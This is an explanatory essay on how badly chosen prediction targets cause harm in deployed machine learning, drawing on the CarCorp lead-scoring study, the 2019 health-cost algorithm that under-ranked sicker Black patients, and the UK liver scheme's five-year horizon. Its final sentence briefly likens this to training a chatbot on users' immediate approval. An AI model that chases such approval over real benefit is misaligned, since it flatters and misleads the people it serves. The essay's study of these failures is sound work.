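# How a badly chosen prediction target causes harm in deployed machine learning systems

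## From a goal to a target variable

Banks, hospitals, courts and social media companies use machine learning systems to make or guide decisions about people. Most of these systems predict some quantity for each person or item, and the organisation acts on the prediction. The quantity has to be in a dataset, but what the organisation cares about often is not. A hospital wants to know which patients most need extra care, but its files hold bills and diagnoses, and one well-known algorithm predicted future spending instead of need. When the predicted quantity differs from the real aim, a model can predict accurately and still lead to bad decisions. Organisations usually choose what to predict before anyone trains a model, and later steps can leave the resulting error unchanged or make it worse.

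The usual technique is supervised learning. Developers collect past cases, each with some known facts (the features) and a recorded outcome. A training procedure adjusts a mathematical function until it can use the features to produce something close to the recorded outcomes. The developers then apply the function to new cases whose outcomes are not yet known. A bank might train on its records of past borrowers, with income and debts as features and repayment as the outcome. Training uses only the information in those records.

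A construct is the thing people care about, such as health need or crime, which they often cannot measure directly. The target variable is the measurable quantity that a model learns to predict, and it is called a proxy when it stands in for a construct. A label is the recorded value of the target variable for one case, such as "repaid" for a particular borrower. The objective is the formula whose value training makes as small or as large as possible, such as the average squared difference between predictions and labels. Problem formulation is the work of turning a practical goal into a question a model can answer, including what to predict, for whom and from which data.

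The distance between the target and the construct varies. It is small when the target is whether a defendant turns up for trial, which a court can record with perfect accuracy, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) point out in the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*. It is large for creditworthiness, an idea lenders created to decide whom to lend to, rather than a trait people simply have or lack. Hiring is similar to lending. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that an employer who wants software to find "good" applicants must first pick a specific, measurable property to count as good. Reasonable people will disagree about which property to pick, and each definition can affect legally protected groups to a different degree.

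### How one company arrived at its target

Practical guides to data mining put problem formulation in the first phase of a project but offer little advice on how to do it. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe the process in unusual detail. One of them worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company from June to November 2017, and conducted more than 50 interviews and wrote more than 400 pages of field notes while there. The project they describe belonged to a subsidiary they call CarCorp. It collected details from people who wanted to finance a car but had low credit scores, between 300 and 600, or little credit history, and sold these details, known as leads, to car dealers. Its managers wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

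Staff disagreed about what lead quality meant. Some tied it to the person's salary, others to whether the dealer had the right car in stock. Everyone on the business side agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, so quality came to mean financeability, or whether the person could get a loan for the car. But dealers had different approval rules, so one might finance a person whom another would reject. The team therefore chose to predict dealers' own decisions, and the task became matching each lead with the dealer most likely to approve it.

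CarCorp had little data on which leads dealers approved. It had processed close to two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers reported their approvals, and they had little incentive to start. So the team turned to credit scores, because they weigh heavily in approvals and the company had some data on them. It could not get exact scores, because US law required each person's consent and people had no reason to give it to a firm that made no lending decisions. But CarCorp had approximate ranges for about a tenth of its leads and hoped to use machine learning to estimate the rest.

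The suppliers also used different score ranges, so one's band might run from 476 to 525 and another's from 451 to 500. While a data scientist was trying to reconcile them, the business analysts suggested using a single cutoff at 500. According to market research and trade wisdom, a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of approval. With only that cutoff to consider, most of the bands could be classed as "above" or "below". A good lead therefore became a person with a credit score above 500.

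The model's accuracy was at best slightly better than a coin flip, and many leads fell in the 476–525 band, which straddles the line. Free tax data by zip code did not help. The team considered buying data from the credit bureau Experian but could not tell whether it would be useful before paying for it, so they decided against it. The project stopped two months later.

No dealer received leads sorted this way, so the study documents how people choose a target but no resulting harm. It does show that the substitutions would have affected the people in the data. Matching leads to dealers would have given nearly everyone a chance with some dealer, while reproducing whatever preferences the dealers already had. The cutoff at 500 would have excluded everyone below it, including some people like those dealers had financed before, though it might also have introduced dealers to unfamiliar kinds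 of applicants. Passi and Barocas do not think it is obvious which is worse. The staff never explicitly debated the question and chose based on cost and available data.

This is one project, which the two researchers picked because the work of formulation was easy to see in it. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) adds breadth with interviews of fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care. They also worked upwards from the data they had, whereas a social scientist would ideally define the construct first and then collect data to fit. They judged candidate targets on five criteria: validity (whether the target captures the construct), simplicity, predictability, portability and the resources required. When a target failed on one of them, the data scientists swapped it for another, as CarCorp did, or combined several outcomes into one, and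 some abandoned the project. Because predictability is one of the criteria, data scientists can choose a target over its rivals for being easy to predict, even though that is no evidence that it is the right thing to predict.

### How a target can disadvantage a group

A poor proxy is often worse for some people than for others. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014), published in the California Law Review in 2016, examined how data mining can discriminate without anyone intending it. Passi and Barocas take from that work three ways in which the choice of target can cause such discrimination.

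An employer may define a good employee by a quality that is more common in some groups than in others. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, gives the example of a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If poorer people live further from work and lose time in traffic, this definition disadvantages them, and immigrants too if they are poorer on average, even when they do the job better than their colleagues. Such effects are not automatically unlawful in the United States, since the employer may have a defensible reason to care about the quality. The case for a different target is much stronger when the alternative would serve the business equally well and exclude fewer people.

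The record of the target may also be less accurate for some groups. A diagnosis is a common proxy for having a condition, and if doctors miss the condition more often in women, the labels understate illness in women. Label bias is a gap between proxy and construct that differs systematically between groups. The lateness example can also involve label bias, because even if a time clock records everyone's arrivals correctly, arrival times may be less informative about the work of people with long journeys.

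Finally, the available features may predict the target less accurately for some groups. In their testimony, Barocas and Selbst describe employers who rely on the reputation of an applicant's university. Members of some protected groups graduate from the favoured universities at lower rates, so the employer misjudges capable people among them more often. This can happen even when the labels are sound. More detailed features would help in this case, but they would not fix a bad label.

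### The proxy gap

The reason lies in what training converges to. Write Y* for the construct, Y for the proxy and X for the features. If training minimises the average squared difference between predictions and labels, then with enough data and a flexible enough model the predictions approach E[Y | X], the average recorded outcome among cases with features X. The decision-maker wanted E[Y* | X], the average of the construct among those same cases. For a model f, the error against the construct splits in two:

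E[Y* | X] − f(X) = (E[Y* | X] − E[Y | X]) + (E[Y | X] − f(X))

The final bracket is ordinary prediction error, which more data or a better model can reduce. The bracket before it is the proxy gap. Changing the model or adding similar records does not affect it.

Some flaws in the labels do not create such a gap. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, point out that if measurement adds only random noise, a model with enough data learns the same predictions it would have learned from correct measurements. The errors average out at each value of X. A gap of the same size for everyone is also fairly harmless if the organisation only ranks people, because the order does not change. Gaps that vary with X put the wrong people at the top of the list.

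Ordinary testing will not reveal the problem. Developers hold back some labelled cases and compare the model's predictions with those labels. The expected squared error in such a test is

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(E[Y | X] − f(X))²]

where Var(Y | X) is the spread of recorded outcomes among cases with the same features. Y* appears nowhere in it. The same goes for calibration, which is agreement between a model's scores and the average outcome actually recorded at each score: a model can be perfectly calibrated to Y with a proxy gap of any size. Passi and Barocas make the point without algebra. If the same process mislabelled the training data and the test data, the test scores give no way to tell when the model is wrong.

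In an invented example, two groups of equal size have the same need for a care programme, 10 points per person. The clinic records 10 for everyone in the first group and 8 for everyone in the second, perhaps because its members see a doctor less often. The programme admits anyone with a predicted need of 9 or more.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| True need | 10 | 10 |
| Recorded need | 10 | 8 |
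| Prediction, model that matches the records exactly | 10 | 8 |
| Admitted by that model | Yes | No |
| Prediction, model that cannot tell the groups apart | 9 | 9 |
| Admitted by that model | Yes | Yes |

The exact model has a test error of zero, but it excludes every member of a group that needs the programme as much as the other group does. The cruder model has an average squared error of 1 against the records. Its error against true need is also 1, while the exact model's is 2. Crude models are not better in general, and with a cutoff of 9.5 this one would have excluded everybody. But improving a model's fit to the records can make it worse at the job people wanted it to do, and the usual test would show only the improvement.

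### What later stages do to the error

A target error is carried through if it reaches deployment at its original size, and amplified if a later stage makes it larger. To tell which has happened, one has to measure the error in the same unit at each stage. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) divides the life of a machine learning system into stages and names seven sources of harm that can enter along the way. The wrong target falls under measurement bias, which covers choosing, collecting and computing the features and labels.

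The choice of target variable determines the size of the gap between the target and the goal. In the clinic, that gap is 2 points for the second group, and it exists as soon as someone accepts recorded need as the target.

Problems from data collection, such as too few examples of some group, are easy to confuse with a bad target. Suresh and Guttag illustrate the difference with a story about two colleagues. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. Her co-worker has trained a hiring model on human ratings of candidates and finds that it rates women poorly. He adds many more women to the data, but the model still rates them poorly because the new labels come from the same kind of human rating. Similarly, collecting ten times as many records from the second group in the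 clinic would only produce ten times as many 8s.

By default, a trained model reproduces the error in its target. Barocas and colleagues say that bias in the definition of the target is "guaranteed to bias the predictions" relative to the construct it stands for, and that well-calibrated models should be expected to reflect the disparities in their data. Training can also enlarge disparities. Suresh and Guttag use the term learning bias for modelling choices that widen differences in performance, and cite experiments in which making a model more compact reduced accuracy most on data with under-represented attributes. Because those experiments concern accuracy on rare kinds of case, they leave open how often training enlarges a disparity that began with the target.

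Evaluation might catch the error, but tests based on the labels tend to favor models that reproduce it. Developers usually train several candidate models and keep the one that scores best on held-out labels. At the clinic, they would keep the exact model, which reproduces the whole error, and discard the cruder one. A paper on "target specification bias", as summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, attributes the neglect of such errors largely to a habit of treating accuracy as agreement with labels. Checking the target requires evidence from outside the labels. This kind of check belongs to the study of measurement validity, which examines whether a measure captures what it is supposed to capture.

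A decision rule then turns the score into an action. The clinic's cutoff turns a shortfall of 2 points into the loss of a place. The consequence is severe, but the cutoff doesn't widen the gap in the score, and it would have admitted everyone if the scores had been correct. People can change the outcome here too. A doctor who knows the patient may overrule the score, or staff may have too little time or context to do more than approve it, a risk that Zuiderveen Borgesius discusses as automation bias. Organisations also use scores for purposes that the developers never tested. Suresh and Guttag give the example of courts that have used tools for predicting reoffending to help set the length of sentences.

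The last stage can create a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs change the data it later learns from. Suppose the clinic's second group, shut out of the programme, now sees doctors even less, and its recorded need drops to 7 while its true need remains 10. Retraining the model on the new records amplifies its error from 2 points to 3. Suresh and Guttag describe a similar loop among factory workers. Managers watch one site more closely, so they record more mistakes there, and the higher count seems to justify watching it even more closely. Barocas and colleagues suspect another loop in published predictions of house prices, where a low forecast may put buyers off and so lower the actual price as well as the recorded one.

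Amplification, in which an error grows, is easy to confuse with reach, in which the same error affects more people. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), drawing on examples from health care in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, warn that algorithms trained on mismeasured proxies can "reproduce and scale up racial bias". An algorithm that a hundred hospitals adopt may harm far more people than one careless administrator could, even if the error per patient is no larger. The remedy in that case is to fix the target. If there has been a feedback loop, a better target may not be enough, since the old decisions have already shaped the new data.

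A system with a doubtful target can also fail for other reasons. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) list the mismatch between target and construct as one of several recurring shortcomings in systems that base decisions about people on predictions. The others include training data that rarely match the setting where the system is used, and good predictions that do not lead to good decisions. Anyone who blames the target for a documented harm has to show that these other shortcomings did not cause it.

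So far, the proxy has been a passive record that drifts from the construct through neglect or bad luck. The drift gets worse when somebody has a reason to change the proxy. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the clinic's managers paid doctors for each patient with a recorded need above 9, recorded need would probably rise even if no one had become sicker. An algorithm that selects actions for their effect on a proxy can distort it in the same way, even if nobody means to cheat.

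## Health spending as a stand-in for health need

Many American hospitals and insurers run care management programmes for patients with complicated illnesses. Dedicated nurses help these patients coordinate their treatment, and their primary care doctors keep extra appointments free for them. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals buy software that scores every patient's risk and concentrate on those with high scores. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

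In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score from one of the largest of these tools. They traced the difference to the target variable. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care, and hospitals treated that prediction as a measure of health need. Outside researchers can rarely trace a disparity to its cause in this way, because developers keep commercial algorithms secret. This team had the algorithm's inputs, scores and target variable, and later medical records for the same patients.

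### From a score to a place in the programme

The study took place at a large academic hospital, which scored its patients at each enrolment period. The system automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile for the programme. For anyone above the 55th, it sent information from the patient's records to their primary care doctor and prompted the doctor to consider enrolment.

The data cover primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White with no other race or ethnicity. Many appear in more than one year, so the data amount to 11,929 patient-years for Black patients and 88,080 for White patients. Everyone had insurance, about seven in ten through a commercial plan and the rest through Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65. The hospital treated them under risk-based contracts, in which a provider gains or loses money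 depending on the cost of its patients' care.

The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, which include age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. It did not use race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

The cost label came from two substitutions. Hospitals wanted to enrol the patients who would benefit most, but that would have required estimating how much the programme would help each one. They instead assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. Developers then used future cost as a proxy for need.

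### Right about cost and wrong about illness

One can check calibration separately for each group. For a score R and a recorded quantity Y, the condition is

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

In other words, patients with the same score should have the same average outcome regardless of their group. Obermeyer and colleagues checked this with cost as Y and then with illness as Y.

Black and White patients with similar risk scores went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Someone who tested the algorithm only against cost, the label it was trained to predict, would have called it unbiased.

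At every score, Black patients were sicker than White patients. At the 97th percentile, where automatic selection began, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. This count relies on recorded diagnoses, which are themselves a proxy, but laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol, than White patients with the same scores. Using earlier clinical studies, the researchers estimated that the gap in blood sugar control alone corresponds to a 30% difference in the risk of death, and the gap in blood pressure to a 7.6% difference.

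The hospital's averages help explain how both results can be true. Black patients had an average of 1.90 active chronic conditions and White patients 1.20, a difference of 58%. But Black patients cost only 12% more, $8,442 a year against $7,540. A model that predicts cost well therefore gives Black patients slightly higher scores on average, but the difference is much smaller than their illnesses would justify. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than White patients with the same specific illnesses.

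Black patients had lower costs for surgery in hospital and for specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. The data do not show why, but the researchers suggest several reasons based on earlier work. Insured patients can still struggle to get to a clinic or to take time off work or childcare, and poorer people face these obstacles more often. Doctors may also treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may trust doctors less. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, those who saw a Black doctor took up significantly more of the preventive care they were offered.

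Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health". This holds for any population in which one group receives less care for the same illness. Leaving race out of the features does not help, because the label itself reflects the shortfall in care. Nearly all of the error came from the proxy gap defined algebraically in the previous section. Ordinary prediction error may have added a little, since Black patients had costs 3% to 4% higher than White patients with the same scores, but that is small compared with the 26% difference in illness.

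### How many places were at stake

To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated a selection with no racial gap in illness at the cutoff. They replaced a White patient just above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient just below it. In a hypothetical case, a White patient with two chronic conditions would give up a place to a Black patient with four. The researchers repeated the swaps until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. With the cutoff for automatic selection at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

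Black patients' original 17.7% share of the programme was already higher than their 11.9% share of the sample, so a hospital that compared only these shares would have seen no shortage of Black patients. It would have had to account for illness to see the bias. If the cutoff selects 3% of the patient-years in the study, the programme had about 3,000 places, and the simulation would move roughly 860 of them from White to Black patients.

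The 46.5% figure depends on strong assumptions. The calculation measures need by counting chronic conditions, so mild high blood pressure counts as much as heart failure. It also uses the conditions patients had during the year, which a real algorithm would have to predict from the previous year's data. Like the hospital's policy, it assumes that sicker people gain more from the programme. The figure is best read as a measure of how far the scores were from treating equally sick patients equally. None of the models the researchers trained produced a share close to 46.5%.

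### Changing only the label

For a more realistic test, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on a random two-thirds of their data, leaving out race. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (spending on emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The researchers then applied each model to the remaining third of the data and looked at the patients it scored at or above the 97th percentile. The table shows the share of all spending and illness those patients accounted for, and the percentage of them who were Black.

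| Label used in training | Share of total cost | Share of avoidable cost | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differed only in their label, so the label explains why the Black share nearly doubled from the top row to the bottom. This comparison is better evidence than the simulation, because a hospital could have used any of these models. The shares are not directly comparable with the original algorithm's 17.7%, because its developers trained it on national data.

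The researchers describe the three models as notably similar in how well they predicted each outcome. That is fair for most of the table, but the biggest loss is not trivial. The patients chosen by the model trained on chronic conditions accounted for 12.1% of total cost, compared with 16.5% for the model trained on cost. A hospital using the chronic-conditions model only to find its most expensive patients would have missed about a quarter of the spending it could have found. However, that model found about 40% more of the chronic illness than the cost model did.

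### What the doctors changed

The score was meant to inform a doctor's decision, and the doctor could in principle have corrected it. Only 1.3% of the patient-years in the sample led to enrolment, while 3% scored above the automatic cutoff. Enrolment depended on the doctors' choices and on administrative matters, such as which practice a patient attended and whether the patient lived in a nursing home.

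Of the people who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. To see how much of this was due to the doctors, the researchers picked patients at random at each percentile of the score, matching the actual enrolment rate there. This group was 18.3% Black. The difference of less than one percentage point could easily be chance (reported P = 0.83). If the doctors had enrolled the patients with the worst predicted health at each percentile, 26.9% of those enrolled would have been Black.

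The doctors also did not select sicker patients overall. Those who enrolled had 3.3% of all the active chronic conditions in the sample, about the same as the 3.4% in the randomly picked group. Choosing by predicted health at each percentile would have raised this to 6.4%. These figures do not prove that the doctors chose badly, because they may have had good reasons that the data do not record, such as knowing which patients would answer a nurse's calls. The figures do show that the doctors barely changed the racial gap in the scores, so the target error carried through to enrollment.

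Obermeyer and colleagues did not test whether a feedback loop widened the racial disparity over time. Such a loop is possible because the algorithm used past costs as a feature and the programme tends to increase spending on primary care and help at home. People who got a place might therefore have scored higher the next year, while people who missed out would not.

The study showed that sicker people were passed over for extra care, but it did not estimate how much worse off this left them. The researchers did run several checks to rule out a large effect of the programme on patients' health measures in the same year, but this was because such an effect would have distorted their comparison of scores with health.

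### Was cost a mistake?

The researchers call cost a reasonable choice of target, which is more generous than popular accounts in which the developers simply confused spending with sickness. The programme was partly meant to save money, and the patients with the highest future costs might offer the largest savings. A hospital with risk-based contracts has a direct interest in finding them.

Cost also had practical advantages. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer said that it is "a very efficient way to summarize how many health care needs someone has", and that it is available in many datasets and needs no cleaning. Cost was also the industry standard. When the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms in 2016, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.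 A developer who switched to predicting illness would probably have done worse in that comparison.

But total cost was a doubtful choice even for a hospital that cared only about money. Evidence shows that care management works mostly by preventing the sudden crises that put people in hospital, and that it increases some other costs. The savings a hospital can hope for are therefore closer to avoidable cost. In the table, the model trained on avoidable cost found more of that cost than the model trained on total cost did (21.5% against 18.7%), and it raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%. Even the model trained on chronic conditions found almost as much avoidable cost as the total cost model, at 18.2%.

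A harder problem is that health need is itself a stand-in for how much a patient would benefit. The hospital wanted to help the people who would benefit most, but a very sick patient may gain little from an extra nurse. *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias* (Rode and Leida, 2020) advises users of risk scores to check whether a high score comes from one very severe condition, such as haemophilia, or from several conditions at once, and whether other doctors are already managing them. A patient with haemophilia may need extremely expensive drugs but very little coordination. Predicting cost or illness would not identify the people whose health would improve most with help. To identify them, researchers would have to compare similar patients with and without the programme, ideally by assigning places at random.

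For this reason, neither 26.7% nor 46.5% is the correct share of Black patients. The correct share could be higher or lower if the programme's benefit depends on something other than the number of illnesses. The case against total cost is still strong, because the programme helps people manage chronic conditions, and nobody has offered a reason why Black patients should benefit less than White patients with the same illnesses. The $1,801 shortfall lowered Black patients' scores even though it was unrelated to how much the programme could help them.

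### The vendor's response

The researchers finished their analysis before they contacted the manufacturer. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own national data, which covered 3,695,943 commercially insured people, and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores.

The researchers and the developer then replaced future cost with a new label, an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. They kept the same features, sample and training process, and still excluded race. The excess fell by 84%, from 48,772 conditions to 7,758. Some of this improvement is due to how they measured it, since a model trained partly on health will do better when the measure is a count of illnesses. But the result shows that the developer could remove most of the gap without collecting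 new kinds of data or redesigning the software.

The paper did not name the product, but New York's regulators identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. On 25 October 2019 the state's financial services superintendent, Linda Lacewell, and its health commissioner, Howard Zucker, wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. In a passage reposted by the AI Incident Database, they argued that the algorithm appeared to favour White patients because it relied on past spending, and White patients had had better access to care.

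UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The study's calibration results support that claim, but it does not answer the criticism, because hospitals were using the scores to find people with complex health needs, which the researchers describe as the algorithm's stated goal. In a news story reposted by the AI Incident Database, Optum also called the study's conclusion "misleading", saying that cost was only one of several things meant to guide selection and that the doctor's expertise mattered most. At the only hospital with published figures, however, doctors' decisions changed the Black share of enrolment by less than a percentage point.

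Obermeyer and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they were working unpaid with the manufacturer on a better predictor of health, which they hoped to include in a future version. There appears to be no public confirmation that a new label ever reached hospitals, and no public account of how New York's inquiry ended. The 84% reduction comes from a test, and it is unclear whether any patient has benefited from it.

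### A cost model without the gap

Other companies sell similar tools, but most initially said little about them. Eight large insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment to *Scientific American*. In 2020, the actuarial firm Milliman published a test of its own products.

Rode and Leida, who work there, examined two models that predict total cost for people on Medicare. They used records from 2016 to score people and records from 2017 to count their chronic conditions. Because the Black people in the data were younger on average, they drew a random sample of White people with a similar spread of ages, leaving 135,247 people in each group. In the top 3% of scores from one model, White people averaged 21.7 chronic conditions and Black people 21.5. In the top 3% from the other model, both groups averaged 22.1. They redrew the sample at random 10,000 times to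 see how much chance mattered, and the difference for the first model never exceeded 5%.

So a model can predict cost without producing the gap that Obermeyer and colleagues found. Rode and Leida think the features explain this. Their models do not use a person's past costs and make little use of past procedures, both of which can be low because someone had trouble getting care. This explanation is plausible and resembles the invented clinic in the previous section, where a model that could not tell two groups apart treated them more equally. But they did not add past costs to the models to see whether a gap appeared.

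Their figures also suggest another explanation, which is that the cost label in the Medicare data may have had little bias for any model to learn, whatever features it used. In the sample matched by age, Black people had about the same number of recorded conditions as White people (9.4 against 9.3) but cost about 7% more ($978 a month against $915). At the hospital in the 2019 study, Black patients cost less than White patients with the same number of conditions.

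Rode and Leida could count only the illnesses that doctors had recorded in claims, and had no laboratory results to check them against. They acknowledge that undiagnosed illness may be more common in one group than another, in which case the count would hide some of the gap. The test also deserves some caution because the company was testing its own product. Still, the result is a good reason to measure the gap in the population where a hospital plans to use the score, rather than assume that every cost model has the bias of the 2019 algorithm.

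### The federal rules since then

The main federal response came in 2024, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. That section bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The rule includes a provision on "patient care decision support tools" (Federal Register, 2024). The law firm Manatt notes in *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* that the term covers tools for risk assessment and eligibility, which would seem to include a score that decides who gets extra care. Compliance became mandatory on 1 May 2025 (McDermott Will & Schulte, *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools, anti-discrimination compliance*, 2025).

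The provision forbids hospitals and other covered organisations to discriminate through such tools. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify the tools they use that have "input variables or factors" measuring race, sex, age or another protected trait, and then to deal with the risk, according to the text in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*. This duty fits the 2019 case badly because the algorithm left out race and its fault was in its prediction target. A hospital would still have had to identify the algorithm because it used age and sex, but that step would not have led anyone to examine the target. The duty would not cover a cost model that used no protected traits as inputs, though the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

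The provision remains in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule, but only where they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected parts, and the provision on decision support tools is not among them. HHS said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the rule's protections against discrimination by race, age and disability. Its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* includes no plan to rewrite the provision.

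How actively HHS will enforce it is less certain. Before the 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology warned in *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* that the department had removed several online compliance resources and gone through a major reorganisation, which made its intentions harder to judge.

A change to a related law may matter more. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme with federal funding. HHS used to apply the ban to practices with a discriminatory effect (disparate impact), even if nobody intended it. In July 2026 HHS ended this with a rule that took effect immediately. It now treats a statistical disparity only as possible evidence of intentional discrimination. HHS argued that the old approach went beyond the statute and pushed organisations to balance their decisions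 by race. The National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, had opposed a similar change at the Department of Justice and warned that without such protections discriminatory effects in health care would be harder to identify and remedy.

The new rule is limited to Title VI, as LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) explains, so the provision on decision support tools remains in place. But the rule makes it doubtful that HHS would use that provision against a tool whose racial effect was unintended. The 2019 algorithm was such a tool. It excluded race, and Obermeyer and colleagues presented it as an example of bias that arises from reasonable choices. *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, from Fox 5 NY, reports that New York's regulators had told UnitedHealth the results were unlawful in their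 state "whether intentional or not". Under Title VI as HHS now applies it, a hospital that used the same scores would be at fault only if it meant to disadvantage Black patients.

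## Liver transplants and a benefit counted over five years

The American care programmes used spending as a substitute for illness. The United Kingdom's system for allocating donated livers has a target much closer to its goal. It predicts how much longer each patient would live with a transplant than without one, but it counts only the next five years. Younger patients often stand to gain most of their extra life after those five years, and the system tends to rank them behind older ones.

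NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body in charge of organ donation, introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme in March 2018. Before then, a donated liver usually went first to the local transplant centre, which chose its sickest suitable patient. Now a computer ranks patients across the country and offers the liver to a named person. NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists two expected results: more years of life from transplanted livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

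The scheme covers livers from donors who died of a brain injury, about half of all donor livers according to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity. When a donor dies because the heart has stopped, the closest centre gets the liver and its doctors choose who receives it. Within the scheme, people with sudden liver failure and a few other groups come first. The score ranks the remaining adults, most of whom have chronic liver disease, sometimes with liver cancer as well. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, counts 2,389 livers that went to patients through this ranking, out of roughly 6,600 transplants over seven and a half years.

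### The area between two curves

The Transplant Benefit Score uses seven facts about the donor and 21 about the patient, including age, blood test results and the cause of the liver disease. One statistical model predicts the patient's survival without a transplant, and another predicts survival with the particular liver on offer. Each has a separate version for patients with cancer. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a presentation for hospital staff, the models of survival without a transplant used the records of 3,859 people without cancer and 660 with it, all of whom joined the waiting list between 2006 and 2012. The models of survival after a transplant used the records of 2,495 transplants in patients without cancer and 430 in patients with it.

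Each model produces a survival curve S(t), the probability that the patient is still alive t years from now. The area under the curve up to year five is the average number of years the patient would live out of the next five. If S₁ is the curve with a transplant and S₀ the curve without one, the score is the area between them:

Benefit = ∫₀⁵ [S₁(t) − S₀(t)] dt

NHSBT expresses the result in days, and nothing that happens after year five affects it. A patient who was certain to survive five years without a transplant and then die in the sixth would score zero at best.

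A working group of NHSBT's Liver Advisory Group developed the scheme with NHSBT's statisticians. The working group recommended ranking by benefit in 2014, and the advisory group approved this in principle in May 2015. The developers chose five years because data for this length of follow-up "were readily available" and data for longer follow-up were not, according to their explanation, which Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* The car-finance team at CarCorp chose its credit score cutoff in much the same way.

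In 2015, three years before launch, a patient group warned in official feedback that "capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". It added that children and small adults had priority for small livers, while young adults had to compete with everyone else. Narayanan and colleagues could not establish why NHSBT kept the limit. They suggest that the developers may not have realised how much it would affect younger patients, because a 2024 paper by the developers lists the limit among the scheme's weaknesses but does not mention this effect.

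*Optimizing Liver Transplant Allocation for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026), which develops an American model for people with liver cancer, also measures benefit as the area between two survival curves over five years.

### Two patients and one liver

The effect of the limit is easiest to see with two invented patients whose futures are known exactly.

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
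| Years lived out of the next five, with a transplant | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Years lived out of the next five, without one | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Gain within five years | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Gain over a lifetime | 25 | 10 |

The score ranks the 60-year-old first by a wide margin, although the 30-year-old would gain two and a half times as many years. The proxy gap is 24.3 years for the younger patient and 7.3 for the older one. More data or a better model would not change the ranking, because the predictions in the table are already perfect. Any objective with a short horizon can misrank choices whose benefits come late. Training a chatbot on its users' immediate approval carries a similar risk.

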